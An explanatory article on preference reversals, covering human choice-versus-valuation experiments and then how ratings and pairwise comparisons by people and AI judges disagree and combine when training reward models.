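O'Donoghue and colleagues work out what people's answers should look like if they have stable preferences but make random errors. Suppose a 50% chance of $30 is worth $12 to someone, and she can have a sure $14 instead. She chooses as if the bet were worth $12 plus or minus a random error, and when asked to value the bet, she states $12 plus or minus another random error. The errors may be larger in one task than in the other, but they are symmetric, so she is as likely to be $3 too high as $3 too low.

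She favours the bet only when she overvalues it by more than $2. She undervalues it half the time and sometimes overvalues it by less than $2, so she favours it less than half the time in both tasks. If her errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of $4 in choices and $1 in valuations, she takes the $14 in 69 percent of her choices and values the bet below $14 in 98 percent of her valuations. The two probabilities are far apart, but both are above one half. If the bet were worth more than $14 to her, both would be below it.

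Researchers have usually tested whether people favour the safer option equally often in both tasks. This example shows that people with stable preferences can still favour it more often in one task than in the other if the errors differ between tasks.

The argument requires the median error to be zero in both tasks. Someone who usually undervalues a bet slightly but occasionally overvalues it by a lot may be right on average, even though most of her valuations are too low. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that if errors only have to average zero, stable preferences can produce any pair of probabilities.

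### Why a mixed group can look inconsistent

Even if every individual's answers fall on the same side of one half, a group's may not. Suppose 50 people prefer a sure amount to a bet, and another 50 prefer the bet. The table shows how often each group favours the sure amount in each task. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Choosing | Valuing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who prefer the sure amount | 95% | 55% |
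| 50 people who prefer the bet | 45% | 5% |
| Everyone | 70% | 30% |

Most choices favour the sure amount and most valuations favour the bet, but nobody's preference has changed. People who prefer the sure amount express that preference more reliably when choosing, and those who prefer the bet express theirs more reliably when valuing the options.

Assuming that the size of people's errors is unrelated to what they prefer rules out this example. Even then, the shares can fall on opposite sides of one half if the smaller group has the stronger preference. Suppose 60 people slightly prefer the sure amount and 40 strongly prefer the bet. In a task with small errors, the sure amount can win a narrow majority. In a noisier task, the 60 answer almost at random while the 40 still mostly favour the bet, so the bet wins a majority.

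If preferences are also spread symmetrically around their average, the group behaves like a single person with the average preference, and both shares must be on the same side of one half. Even then, O'Donoghue and colleagues show that, under common assumptions, if errors are larger in one task than in the other, the shares are equal only when the sure amount equals the average value of the bet.

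### Testing 747 experiments

O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these results to two datasets. One contains 323 earlier experiments, nearly all on preference reversals, averaging about 100 people per task. The other contains 424 experiments from two recent studies by McGranaghan and colleagues, in which the same people made choices and gave valuations.

In 72 percent of the earlier experiments and 80 percent of the newer ones, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations implied. The usual test for equal shares rejects equality in 67 and 55 percent of them, respectively.

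The next table gives results for each set of assumptions about stable preferences. The second column gives an example of what each set allows if 70 percent of people choose the safer option. The last two columns show how many experiments fall outside the allowed region and, in brackets, how many do so by a statistically significant margin.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Lowest share of valuations that can favour the safer option | Earlier experiments outside | Newer experiments outside |
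|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are symmetric | 20% | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Errors don't depend on preferences | 35% | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| Preferences are symmetric | 50% | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

Even under the strongest of these assumptions, O'Donoghue and colleagues can't reject stable preferences in 80 percent of the earlier experiments and 88 percent of the newer ones.

This is weaker support for stability than it may appear. If stability and all three assumptions held in every experiment, the test should reject at most about 5 percent of them, so rejection rates of 20 and 12 percent are too high to be due to chance alone. Stability or at least one of the assumptions probably fails in some experiments.

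The test also has little power to detect unstable preferences. Suppose 57 of 100 people choose the safer option but only 30 of 100 value it more highly. The test can't reject stability, because 57 percent is too close to one half for a sample of that size.

A larger sample wouldn't always help. Imagine that, of 100 people, 55 prefer the safer option in both tasks, 10 prefer the riskier one in both, and 35 prefer the safer option when choosing but the riskier one when valuing. The safer option is then preferred by 90 percent when choosing and 55 percent when valuing. Both shares are above one half, so they would pass the test as consistent with stable preferences, even though 35 people changed theirs.

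### Linking each person's answers

The newer data allow stronger tests because they include each person's choice and valuation. O'Donoghue and colleagues first used the average valuation to predict choices. People chose the safer option 64.5 percent of the time when the amount on offer was above the average valuation and 36.4 percent when it was below, which is consistent with stable preferences.

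They then considered people who were offered almost exactly the amount they had stated. A stated value contains error, so if someone states $14 when the average is $12, her true value is probably somewhere in between. She should therefore take a sure $14 more than half the time, whereas she would take it half the time if her stated value were exact. Someone who states an amount below the average should take that amount less than half the time.

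People whose stated amounts were above the average chose the safer option 63.4 percent of the time, as predicted. But those whose amounts were below the average also chose it more than half the time, at 55.1 percent. The researchers sorted the answers into 40 bins, and the prediction held in only 22 of them.

For their most powerful tests, O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and errors are normally distributed. They divided the data into 84 groupings, each with one valuation task and four or six related choices at different amounts. The valuations and the choices each give an estimate of people's average value. If average preferences are stable, the two estimates should differ only by sampling error. They rejected this in 65 groupings (77 percent) using one statistical method and in 69 (82 percent) using another.

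The differences had no overall direction. In 54 percent of the groupings by one method and 48 percent by the other, people looked more cautious when choosing. The direction did vary with the type of problem, however. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimated how often someone who had stated the average valuation would take the safer option if offered exactly that amount. With stable preferences, the answer should be 50 percent. Their estimates averaged 62 percent when people compared a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble, 37 percent when the gamble had three outcomes, and 50 percent when people compared two gambles.

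In 80 percent of these experiments, people chose the safer option more often than their valuations favoured it, yet they weren't more cautious overall when choosing. Noise can explain much of this. If preferences are stable, the estimates imply that choices are much noisier than valuations. In about 70 percent of the answers, the amount on offer was below the average valuation, so most people should have favoured the riskier option. The extra noise in choices raises the share choosing the safer option towards one half, above the share of valuations that favour it.

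### What the tests leave undecided

When one of these tests rejects stability, preferences may be unstable, or the test may rely on a false assumption about errors or about how preferences are distributed. There is direct evidence against the assumption that preferences and errors are symmetric. If they were, the valuations would be symmetric too, but the median valuation was $2.77 above the average.

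The test on the 84 groupings compares only average preferences, so it could miss people whose preferences change in opposite directions. Most of the estimated correlations between choices and valuations were around 0.3 to 0.4, but the underlying preferences may be more closely related, because random errors weaken such correlations. A correlation of this size doesn't show whether people have one noisy preference or construct related preferences in each task.

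The original reversals may still have an overall direction even though the newer data show none, because the two sets of experiments used different tasks. In the newer data, people matched one option to another, whereas in most of the 323 earlier experiments they priced a P-bet and a $-bet separately. O'Donoghue and colleagues used data collected for another purpose, and they suggest new experiments to check the pattern by type of problem.

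Asking each person the same questions many times would require fewer assumptions. If someone usually chooses the P-bet but usually puts a higher price on the $-bet, symmetric errors around one stable preference can't explain her answers. The repeated choices that Loomes and Pogrebna collected come close to this test, and they count against the idea that symmetric errors explain everything. But even a clear result for every individual wouldn't show whether people construct a new preference when they name a price or report a stable one with a bias, since either could make a person's typical price conflict with her typical choice.

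## Do people and AI judges rank AI answers differently when rating and when comparing?

Developers of AI chatbots also have to decide how to ask what people prefer. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained to produce text. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. They then have it write several answers to the same instruction and ask people or another language model to judge them. They use these judgments to train a reward model, which scores new answers. They can then pick the highest-scoring of many answers (best-of-n selection) or train the language model to write higher-scoring ones. To test the resulting model, they collect more judgments, often comparing its answers with those of a reference model.

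A judge can score one answer alone (pointwise judgment) or choose the better of two (pairwise judgment). These methods differ in both the response they require, a score or a choice, and the number of answers the judge sees, so the earlier experiments give two reasons to expect reversals.

### Ties and reversals

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether ratings and comparisons agree. They had Alpaca-7B, a small early language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then rated the answers from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs. People recruited online did the same for 500 of the pairs, and the researchers pooled three people's judgments on each. To check the ratings against the comparisons, they counted the higher-rated answer in each pair as the winner and equal ratings as a tie.

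They report that the two methods disagreed on about 60 percent of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5. This figure includes pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Regrouping their results separates these pairs from strict reversals, where the two methods gave opposite winners.

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie under both methods | 13.3% | 27.7% |
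| Tie under one method only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements therefore involve a tie. Strict reversals are much rarer, but when both methods gave a winner, the winners were opposite in 34 percent of cases for people and 38 percent for GPT-3.5. Two unrelated methods would give opposite winners about half the time.

A judge can give two answers the same rating and still prefer one of them. If the judge thinks one answer deserves 5.4 and the other 4.6, both become a 5 on a scale of whole numbers, but the first wins a direct comparison, even though the judge's preference hasn't changed. GPT-3.5 gave most answers a 5 or a 6, so 57 percent of its pairs tied.

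Ties in the comparisons arose differently for people and for GPT-3.5. People could say that two answers were equally good or bad, but were told to do so sparingly. GPT-3.5 had to pick a winner. Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its verdict changed, which happened for 47 percent of pairs. These ties are contradictory verdicts, so we can learn little from them about whether the model judged the answers equally good.

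### Noise or a change in what counts?

In the experiments with bets, the direction of the reversals was informative because the two bets had different features. Here people reversed in favour of response 1 about as often as in favour of response 2 (6.4 and 7.8 percent of pairs), but the labels are arbitrary, so this would happen whether or not the reversals were random. If people always preferred the livelier answer when comparing and the more accurate one when rating, the two kinds of reversal would still be about equally common, because the livelier answer is sometimes response 1 and sometimes response 2.

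To find a systematic shift, a researcher has to label the answers by some feature and count again. Bansal and colleagues checked length. The answers people preferred in comparisons and the ones they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings didn't rise steadily with length. So a preference for longer answers under one method doesn't explain the reversals, at least for these answers, which were all fairly short.

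Among the human judges, thirteen people did the rating and another thirteen did the comparing, so no individual reversed their own ranking, and differences between people add to any effect of the method. Different people may also have rated the two answers in a pair. If those who rated the worse answer were more generous, it could get the higher rating, much as a mock juror who thinks in large sums can punish the better firm more.

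To judge the size of the effect, we can look at how well people agree when they all use the same method. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's pairwise verdicts with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7 percent. Scored the same way, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1 percent of the time (40.6 percent full agreement, plus half of the 45.0 percent where only one side was a tie). So ratings matched comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched those of other people. But one person's verdict is noisier than the pooled verdicts of three, so if the method made no difference, we would expect the pooled ratings and pooled comparisons to agree somewhat better than they did.

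The reversed pairs also seem to have been closer in quality. People's ratings of the two answers differed by 1.28 points on average when rating and comparing gave opposite winners, and by 1.58 points when both gave the same winner. Random errors would produce this pattern, but so would a change in what people attend to, because either is more likely to reverse the order of two answers that are close in quality.

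In another test, Bansal and colleagues collected ratings of both answers side by side, using the same 1-to-7 scale as the separate ratings. The side-by-side ratings implied a different result from the separate ratings in 58 percent of 500 pairs. Because the scale was the same, a difference in response format can't explain the disagreement. However, the 58 percent includes ties, and without a second round of separate ratings, we don't know how often two such rounds would have disagreed.

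People's explanations suggest that they may look for different things when rating than when comparing. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling" and following a long list of rules. The first answer was short and broke some of the rules. The second was a longer story about two people sharing an orange, and it broke more of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison." Those who rated each answer separately gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because of the broken rules.

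This example fits the idea that people who see only one answer judge it against whatever reference they have, which here was the list of rules. People who saw both answers could see that neither followed the instructions, so they may have used something else to choose between them. But the same paper's abstract describes a case that seems to go the other way, in which people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. A few examples can't show whether either pattern is common, or which is more common.

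### Each method favours its own product

An experiment with reward models gives better evidence of a systematic difference. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and for each instruction, each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. Judges then evaluated the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, by rating them or by comparing them.

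When people compared the answers, Alpaca-7B beat DaVinci-003 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model (counting a tie as half a win). Using a reward model trained on ratings to select Alpaca-7B's answers raised this to 39.2 percent, and using one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1 percent. When people rated the answers instead, the two reward models did about equally well. The one trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 percentage points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3, a difference of about four of the 553 instructions.

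The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the evaluator. The table shows win rates against DaVinci-003 with a different model, RoBERTa-Large, as the reward model.

| Reward model trained on | Evaluated by ratings | Evaluated by comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Comparisons | 42.0% | 47.3% |
| Ratings turned into comparisons | 46% | 45% |

Each kind of training looked better when GPT-3.5 evaluated the results by the same method, rating or comparing, that had produced the training data. This suggests that GPT-3.5 consistently favored somewhat different things when it rated and when it compared. If the two sets of judgments had differed only by random errors, a reward model could not have learned anything from those errors that would help it on new instructions. A noisier or smaller set might still have produced a worse reward model, but that model should have done worse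 under both evaluations.

Developers train a reward model on ratings with a different formula from the one they use for comparisons, which could have caused the crossover. To test this, Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into winners and losers and used the same formula for both. The crossover became smaller but didn't disappear (last row), so the difference in formulas can't fully explain it.

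These results don't show which qualities led GPT-3.5 to prefer an answer under each method. GPT-3.5 also supplied the training judgments, so a reward model that learned the quirks of those judgments would score well when GPT-3.5 did the evaluating. A developer who trains and tests with the same judge and the same method could therefore overestimate the improvement.

### Finer scores

Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5 are now very old models, and later studies have tested newer AI judges. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) took about 10,800 pairs of answers from a range of models and had each judge both score the answers from 1 to 5 and compare them. The scores conflicted with the comparisons for 23.3 percent of pairs with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B as the judge and 28.0 percent with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

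They describe the conflict as lower-rated answers beating higher-rated ones, but their formula also counts pairs in which only one method gave a tie. If any such ties occurred, the strict reversal rate is lower than these figures. We also can't conclude from the figures that judges have improved since GPT-3.5, because Wang and colleagues balanced their data across the whole range of scores, so many pairs probably differed more in quality than two answers by Alpaca-7B.

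They blame the conflicts mainly on coarse scores and propose two remedies. One is to have the judge score answers out of 100. The other uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible score before it gives one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and gives another a 90 percent chance of a 4 and a 10 percent chance of a 3. Both would normally get a 4, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.9. (The numbers are invented.)

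Together, the remedies reduced the conflict rate to 14.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6 percent for GPT-4o. This supports the view that many conflicts come from the scale. But not all the remaining conflicts are reversals. Nearly continuous scores seldom tie, so almost every pair that the judge calls a tie in a comparison counts as a conflict.

In one case, the type of judge affected the conflict rate more than the remedies did. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained for step-by-step reasoning, had a conflict rate of 58.8 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics damaged the DeepSeek model's ability to judge. That explanation is a guess based on one small model and may not apply to larger reasoning models.

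### What a tied score conceals

When developers use scores to select an answer, ties lower the average quality of the answers they select. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the example of four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74.

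Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two-thirds of the time.

GPT-5 also compared 7,000 of the pairs directly. Landesberg used "recovery" to measure how much this helped. Recovery is 0 percent if the judge does no better than chance and 100 percent if it always picks the answer with the higher stored quality score.

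| | Scoring each answer | Comparing the two |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it gave a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Comparing answers made GPT-5 a little more accurate when it picked a winner, but the larger change was that it nearly always picked one. GPT-5 gave tied scores in 3,662 pairs where one answer was better by the stored measure. When it compared the answers in these pairs, it picked a winner 97.9 percent of the time and was right 78.5 percent of the time, so it could detect differences that its scores had not shown.

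These results are for choosing between two answers. Choosing among four takes up to six comparisons. In a stricter test that accounted for the extra comparisons, Landesberg found that GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 did worse by comparing answers than by scoring them. The stored quality scores are also only a stand-in for what people want.

Counting ties as errors can make a judge look worse than chance. In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), which counts them this way, the language model Qwen2.5-7B identified the answer that suited a user's request in 43.8 percent of pairs when it scored answers one at a time, and in 58.2 percent when it judged them as a list. If, for example, 30 percent of the pairs tied, a judge that was right in 62.5 percent of the others would get 43.8 percent, even though it does better than chance when its scores differ.

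### Asking the same judge again

Strict reversals are only interesting if they happen more often than a judge contradicts itself under a single method. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge pairs of answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison and score 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the comparisons went against the judge's majority verdict. If that rate held for every task, two runs of the same comparison would disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5 percent of the time. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the contradictions were concentrated in certain tasks. Noise alone could therefore explain strict reversals at around that rate.

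The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet the judges often picked a clear winner. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can amplify differences that don't exist, but the evidence for this is weak. Individual scores varied by about 0.6 points between runs, so a gap of 0.36 between two averages of 50 scores is roughly three times the likely error. The statistical test measured whether one model's answers scored higher across all the tasks, so it could miss real differences that favoured one model on some tasks and the other on the rest. GPT-5's success with tied pairs also suggests that a comparison can detect a small but real difference.

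People don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 68 percent of 75 cases. This rose to 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better, and fell to 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The other 32 percent may include cases where people changed to "about the same", so they may not all be reversals. In the 2023 data, when people comparing two answers picked a winner, the raters favoured the other answer 21 percent of the time. Ordinary inconsistency between human judgments could account for this, so it doesn't show that rating and comparing lead to different preferences.

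People's ratings also differ because they use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, one person's average rating was 2.30 out of 5 and another's was 3.65. Each person's share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10 to 81 percent. People agreed more closely when comparing, although some never called a tie and others did so in a quarter of their comparisons.

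### Close pairs and distant pairs

Any imperfect judge should give inconsistent verdicts on two answers of nearly equal quality, and choosing the worse one does little harm. Brocai and Becker (2026) therefore argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that overall inconsistency rates are misleading. They had six models (GPT-5.4-nano and mini, two sizes of Ministral-3 and two of Gemma-3) compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Each model saw every pair in both orders.

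Among the quarter of school-text pairs that teachers ranked closest together, GPT-5.4-mini picked the same text in both orders 66 percent of the time. Among the quarter they ranked furthest apart, it did so 96 percent of the time. Across the judges and both sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted how well a judge's overall ranking matched the human one (a correlation of 0.90), but consistency on close pairs predicted it poorly (0.25). The smaller Gemma model picked the same school text in both orders only 22 percent of the time, yet its ranking was almost as accurate as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which did so 78 percent of the time.

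All of these judgments were comparisons, so the study doesn't test whether scores would give different winners. But it suggests counting reversals separately for close pairs and for pairs that differ a lot. Reversals between nearly equal answers are probably noise, while reversals between very different answers suggest that the judge applies a different standard when scoring. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that scores and comparisons conflicted for every model it tested, most of all on its harder set of answers. One likely reason is that the harder set has more close pairs.

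### Irrelevant features

If comparing answers makes differences easier to see, it may also lead judges to give weight to differences that shouldn't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant features that AI judges like to lower-quality answers. This changed the judges' preferences in about 35 percent of cases when they compared answers, but only 9 percent when they scored them. The researchers knew which answer they had altered, so this experiment, unlike the 2023 table, shows which way the judgments shifted.

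It is therefore some of the best evidence that AI judges reward different things when rating than when comparing. Coarse scores may explain part of the gap, because a feature that makes an answer slightly more appealing can decide a close comparison without changing a whole-number score. Even so, developers who train on comparisons have more reason to worry that the language model will learn to add such features, but training on scores loses more of the small but real differences between answers.

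Nobody has such clear evidence for people. The data released with *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) could help. They include 18,750 human ratings of AI answers and 12,500 human comparisons, with 25 ratings for each answer, enough to average out much of the noise. A researcher could label the answers by features such as length or accuracy, then check whether the same kind of answer keeps winning comparisons while getting lower ratings.

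## What does a reward model learn when ratings and comparisons are mixed?

Developers who have collected both ratings and comparisons usually want to train on both. But a reward model gives each answer only one score, and ratings and comparisons sometimes rank the same two answers in opposite orders. Which answer gets the higher score then depends on how the developers combine the judgments.

### Two losses and one hidden score

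Training adjusts a reward model to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss measures how badly the model's scores fit people's judgments. For ratings, developers commonly use the squared error:

rating loss = (r(A) − rating of A)²,

where r(A) is the model's score for answer A. If people rated the answer 4 and the model gives it 3.5, the loss is 0.25.

A comparison doesn't supply a number for the score to match. Developers therefore use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

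chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal, 73 percent if A leads by 1 and 88 percent if A leads by 2. The loss is then

comparison loss = −log(the chance the model gave to the answer people preferred).

If A leads by 1, the loss is 0.31 when people prefer A and 1.31 when they prefer B.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities of preferring one answer to another. Ratings can show whether an answer is any good, which is one reason to combine them with comparisons. Comparisons can still separate two answers that both got a 4.

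The simplest way to mix ratings and comparisons is to add their two losses and train one set of scores on the total. This makes sense if each answer has one hidden score that produces both kinds of judgment. A rating would be that score plus a random error, and a comparison would follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same scores. If the errors are independent and the losses are suitably weighted, minimising the total loss finds the scores that make all the judgments most probable.

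Jeon, Milli and Dragan extended this idea in 2020 to many other kinds of feedback. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) explains that they treat each piece of feedback as a noisy choice guided by one reward, with a coefficient for how reliably people choose.

The hidden score plays the same role as v(x) in the standard theory of choice. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on models that score pictures, notes that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes people's preferences depend on the quality of each item and not on any interaction between the two items. The formula therefore cannot account for a feature that matters more when people see two answers side by side.

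Ratings and comparisons may fail to fit one set of scores because they use different units, because one is noisier than the other, or because people weight the features differently when rating than when comparing.

### Different units

Suppose that when two answers are one rating point apart, people choose the higher-rated one 90 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this rate when the scores differ by 2.2, but the rating loss is lowest when they differ by 1. One set of scores can't fit both the ratings and the comparisons, even though they rank the two answers in the same order.

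The solution is to let the model convert its scores into ratings:

predicted rating = a + b × r(A).

Training can find a and b along with the scores, and here b would be about 0.45. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible conversion called an ordered logit. It places cut-off points along the range of hidden scores, and an answer gets a 4 if its score, plus some noise, falls between the cut-offs for 4. The cut-offs needn't be evenly spaced, so moving from 3 to 4 can take a larger improvement than moving from 4 to 5.

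The units can differ greatly in practice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that reward models trained on ratings from 0 to 4 typically gave scores in that range. Their best model, trained on ratings and then on comparisons, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. If a developer averaged the two models' raw scores, the second model's scores would usually determine which response ranked highest.

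Converting the units doesn't change the order of the answers, as long as b is positive. The conversion therefore solves the problem when ratings and comparisons agree on the order, but it can't reconcile them when they disagree.

### Different noise

Suppose the comparisons put A ahead of B by 1 point, with a typical error of 0.5 points, and the ratings put B ahead by 0.5 points, with a typical error of 1 point. A simple average puts A ahead by 0.25 points. But the ratings have twice the typical error, so statisticians would give them a quarter of the weight they give the comparisons, which puts A ahead by 0.7 points.

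This weighting helps when judgments are scarce and their errors are random. It relies on knowing what the errors are like, and these can differ between methods. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Luu, Lee and colleagues had Google's Gemini judge how well simulated robots did their tasks. They chose ratings over comparisons partly because AI judges often report a preference between two attempts that are equally good or bad.

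Early in training, almost every attempt was bad, so in some batches every attempt had the same rating, and the reward model tended to predict the most common rating for everything. Luu and colleagues made sure that each batch included every rating, gave rare ratings more weight and used a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. A standard correction that assumes a fixed rate of random errors didn't work well.

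Mixing several kinds of feedback can also protect against noise in one of them. Baur and colleagues trained their learner on simulated comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and signals to stop, then made one kind noisier without adjusting the learner to account for it. In two simple navigation tasks, noisier comparisons cut the performance of a learner trained only on comparisons to 79 and 25 percent of its usual level. For a learner trained only on ratings, noisier ratings cut it to 72 and 51 percent. With all four kinds of feedback, performance stayed at or above 90 percent when either the comparisons or the ratings were noisier, but fell by half or more when the demonstrations were.

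None of this helps if the errors tend to go in the same direction. If people who rate answers consistently give fluency more weight than people who compare them, collecting more ratings only measures that difference more precisely.

### Different weights

Contingent weighting, in which the importance of a feature depends on the kind of answer people give, causes a conflict that neither correction removes. Suppose people notice only accuracy and fluency. They give accuracy a weight of 0.7 and fluency 0.3 when comparing answers, but weight the two equally when rating them. (All the numbers are invented.)

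| | Accuracy | Fluency | Score from comparisons | Score from ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Answer B | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

A leads by 0.1 in comparisons, and B leads by 0.5 in ratings. Suppose the reward model learns a simple average of the two sets of weights, and let λ be the share that comes from ratings. Then

A's lead = 0.1 × (1 − λ) − 0.5 × λ = 0.1 − 0.6λ.

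A and B score the same when λ is one sixth. With a smaller share of ratings, the reward model scores A higher, and with a larger share it scores B higher. If the shares are equal, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and B leads by 0.2. The mixture of data determines which answer scores higher, even though nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind.

Changing the units only changes the value of λ at which the winner switches. If the developer shrinks the ratings to a fifth of their size, B's lead in ratings falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the switch happens at a λ of one half instead of one sixth. Treating the ratings as noisier has a similar effect. If the developer has equal amounts of both kinds of data but gives the ratings a quarter of the weight, λ falls from one half to one fifth, and B still leads by 0.02. Either correction could make A win, but neither is a reason to think A is better.

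The value of λ also depends on how steeply each loss rises, not just on the proportion of judgments that are ratings. When two scores are nearly equal, the rating loss rises eight times as fast as the comparison loss as the model moves away from the best fit. The difference between two answers' scores has twice the variance of a single score, which reduces the ratio to four. So if a developer adds the losses together, and accuracy and fluency vary independently by equal amounts, each rating counts for about as much as four comparisons. One rating for every 20 comparisons would then be enough to give A and B equal scores.

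The price of the judgments could even determine which option wins. In their 2023 experiment, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 AI ratings and $600 for 46,500 AI comparisons. At those prices, a developer who spent the same amount on each would get about twice as many ratings as comparisons, more than enough for B to win.

Real reward models are neural networks that use thousands of features, so mixing the data won't usually produce an exact average of two sets of weights. But no model that gives each answer one score can rank both A above B and B above A.

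### Ratings first, then comparisons

Wang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators saw an instruction and two answers, rated each answer on five qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. At least three people usually judged each pair. The researchers discarded pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference overall, which left 7,118 pairs.

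They then trained versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on ratings alone, comparisons alone, or ratings and then comparisons. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers a higher score.

| Comparison loss | Comparisons alone | Ratings, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Requires a larger lead for a stronger preference | 91.5 | 93.0 |
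| Counts stronger preferences more | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so adding comparisons improved the score with only one of the three losses. That gain was 0.7 points, or about 21 tasks if all tasks count equally. Ratings and comparisons may contain complementary information, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the gain supporting that conclusion is small.

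Their data do show that comparisons can capture preferences that ratings miss. In 45.5 percent of pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating, people still consistently preferred one of them. Wang and colleagues also found in early experiments that converting ratings into comparisons gave worse results than collecting comparisons directly.

The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated 0.90 with how strongly people preferred one to the other. But the same people gave both judgments in one sitting, and they saw both answers when they rated them. The correlation is therefore little evidence of how closely ratings and preferences would agree if people rated each answer without seeing the other.

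Reversals can also occur when the scores from ratings and comparisons are highly correlated. If accuracy and fluency in the example above are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.93 but put 12 percent of pairs in opposite orders.

Training on the ratings first and the comparisons second doesn't resolve those conflicts. A long enough second stage would move the weights towards 0.7 and 0.3, and a short one would leave them closer to equal, so the developer would be setting λ by choosing how long the second stage runs.

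### Separate scores

A reward model can also have two outputs. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains one output on comparisons and the other on ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Both use the same internal representation of the answer, and training minimises the sum of their losses. Because each output has its own weights, the model can predict that people will choose answer A but rate answer B higher.

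Each output did better than a model trained only on its own kind of data. With Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the comparison output scored 71.0 on RewardBench, compared with 64.2 for a model trained on the same 40,000 comparisons without the ratings. With the larger Mistral-7B, the average of the rating outputs scored 79.9, compared with 66.0 for a model trained only on ratings. The combined models were trained on more data, which could account for some of the improvement. But averaging two separately trained models worked less well, and did worse than the comparison model alone in one test of choosing the best of many answers.

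Zhang and colleagues prove that a high score from comparisons guarantees a minimum average score from ratings if the two are positively correlated. An answer therefore can't do extremely well on one and terribly on the other. But the two scores can still put a particular pair of answers in different orders, as the example with a correlation of 0.93 shows.

When the two outputs rank answers differently, the developer has to choose one or combine them. Zhang and colleagues got similar results from using the comparison output alone and from averaging it with the ratings. For answers A and B, though, A would score higher on the comparison output and B would score higher on an equal average.

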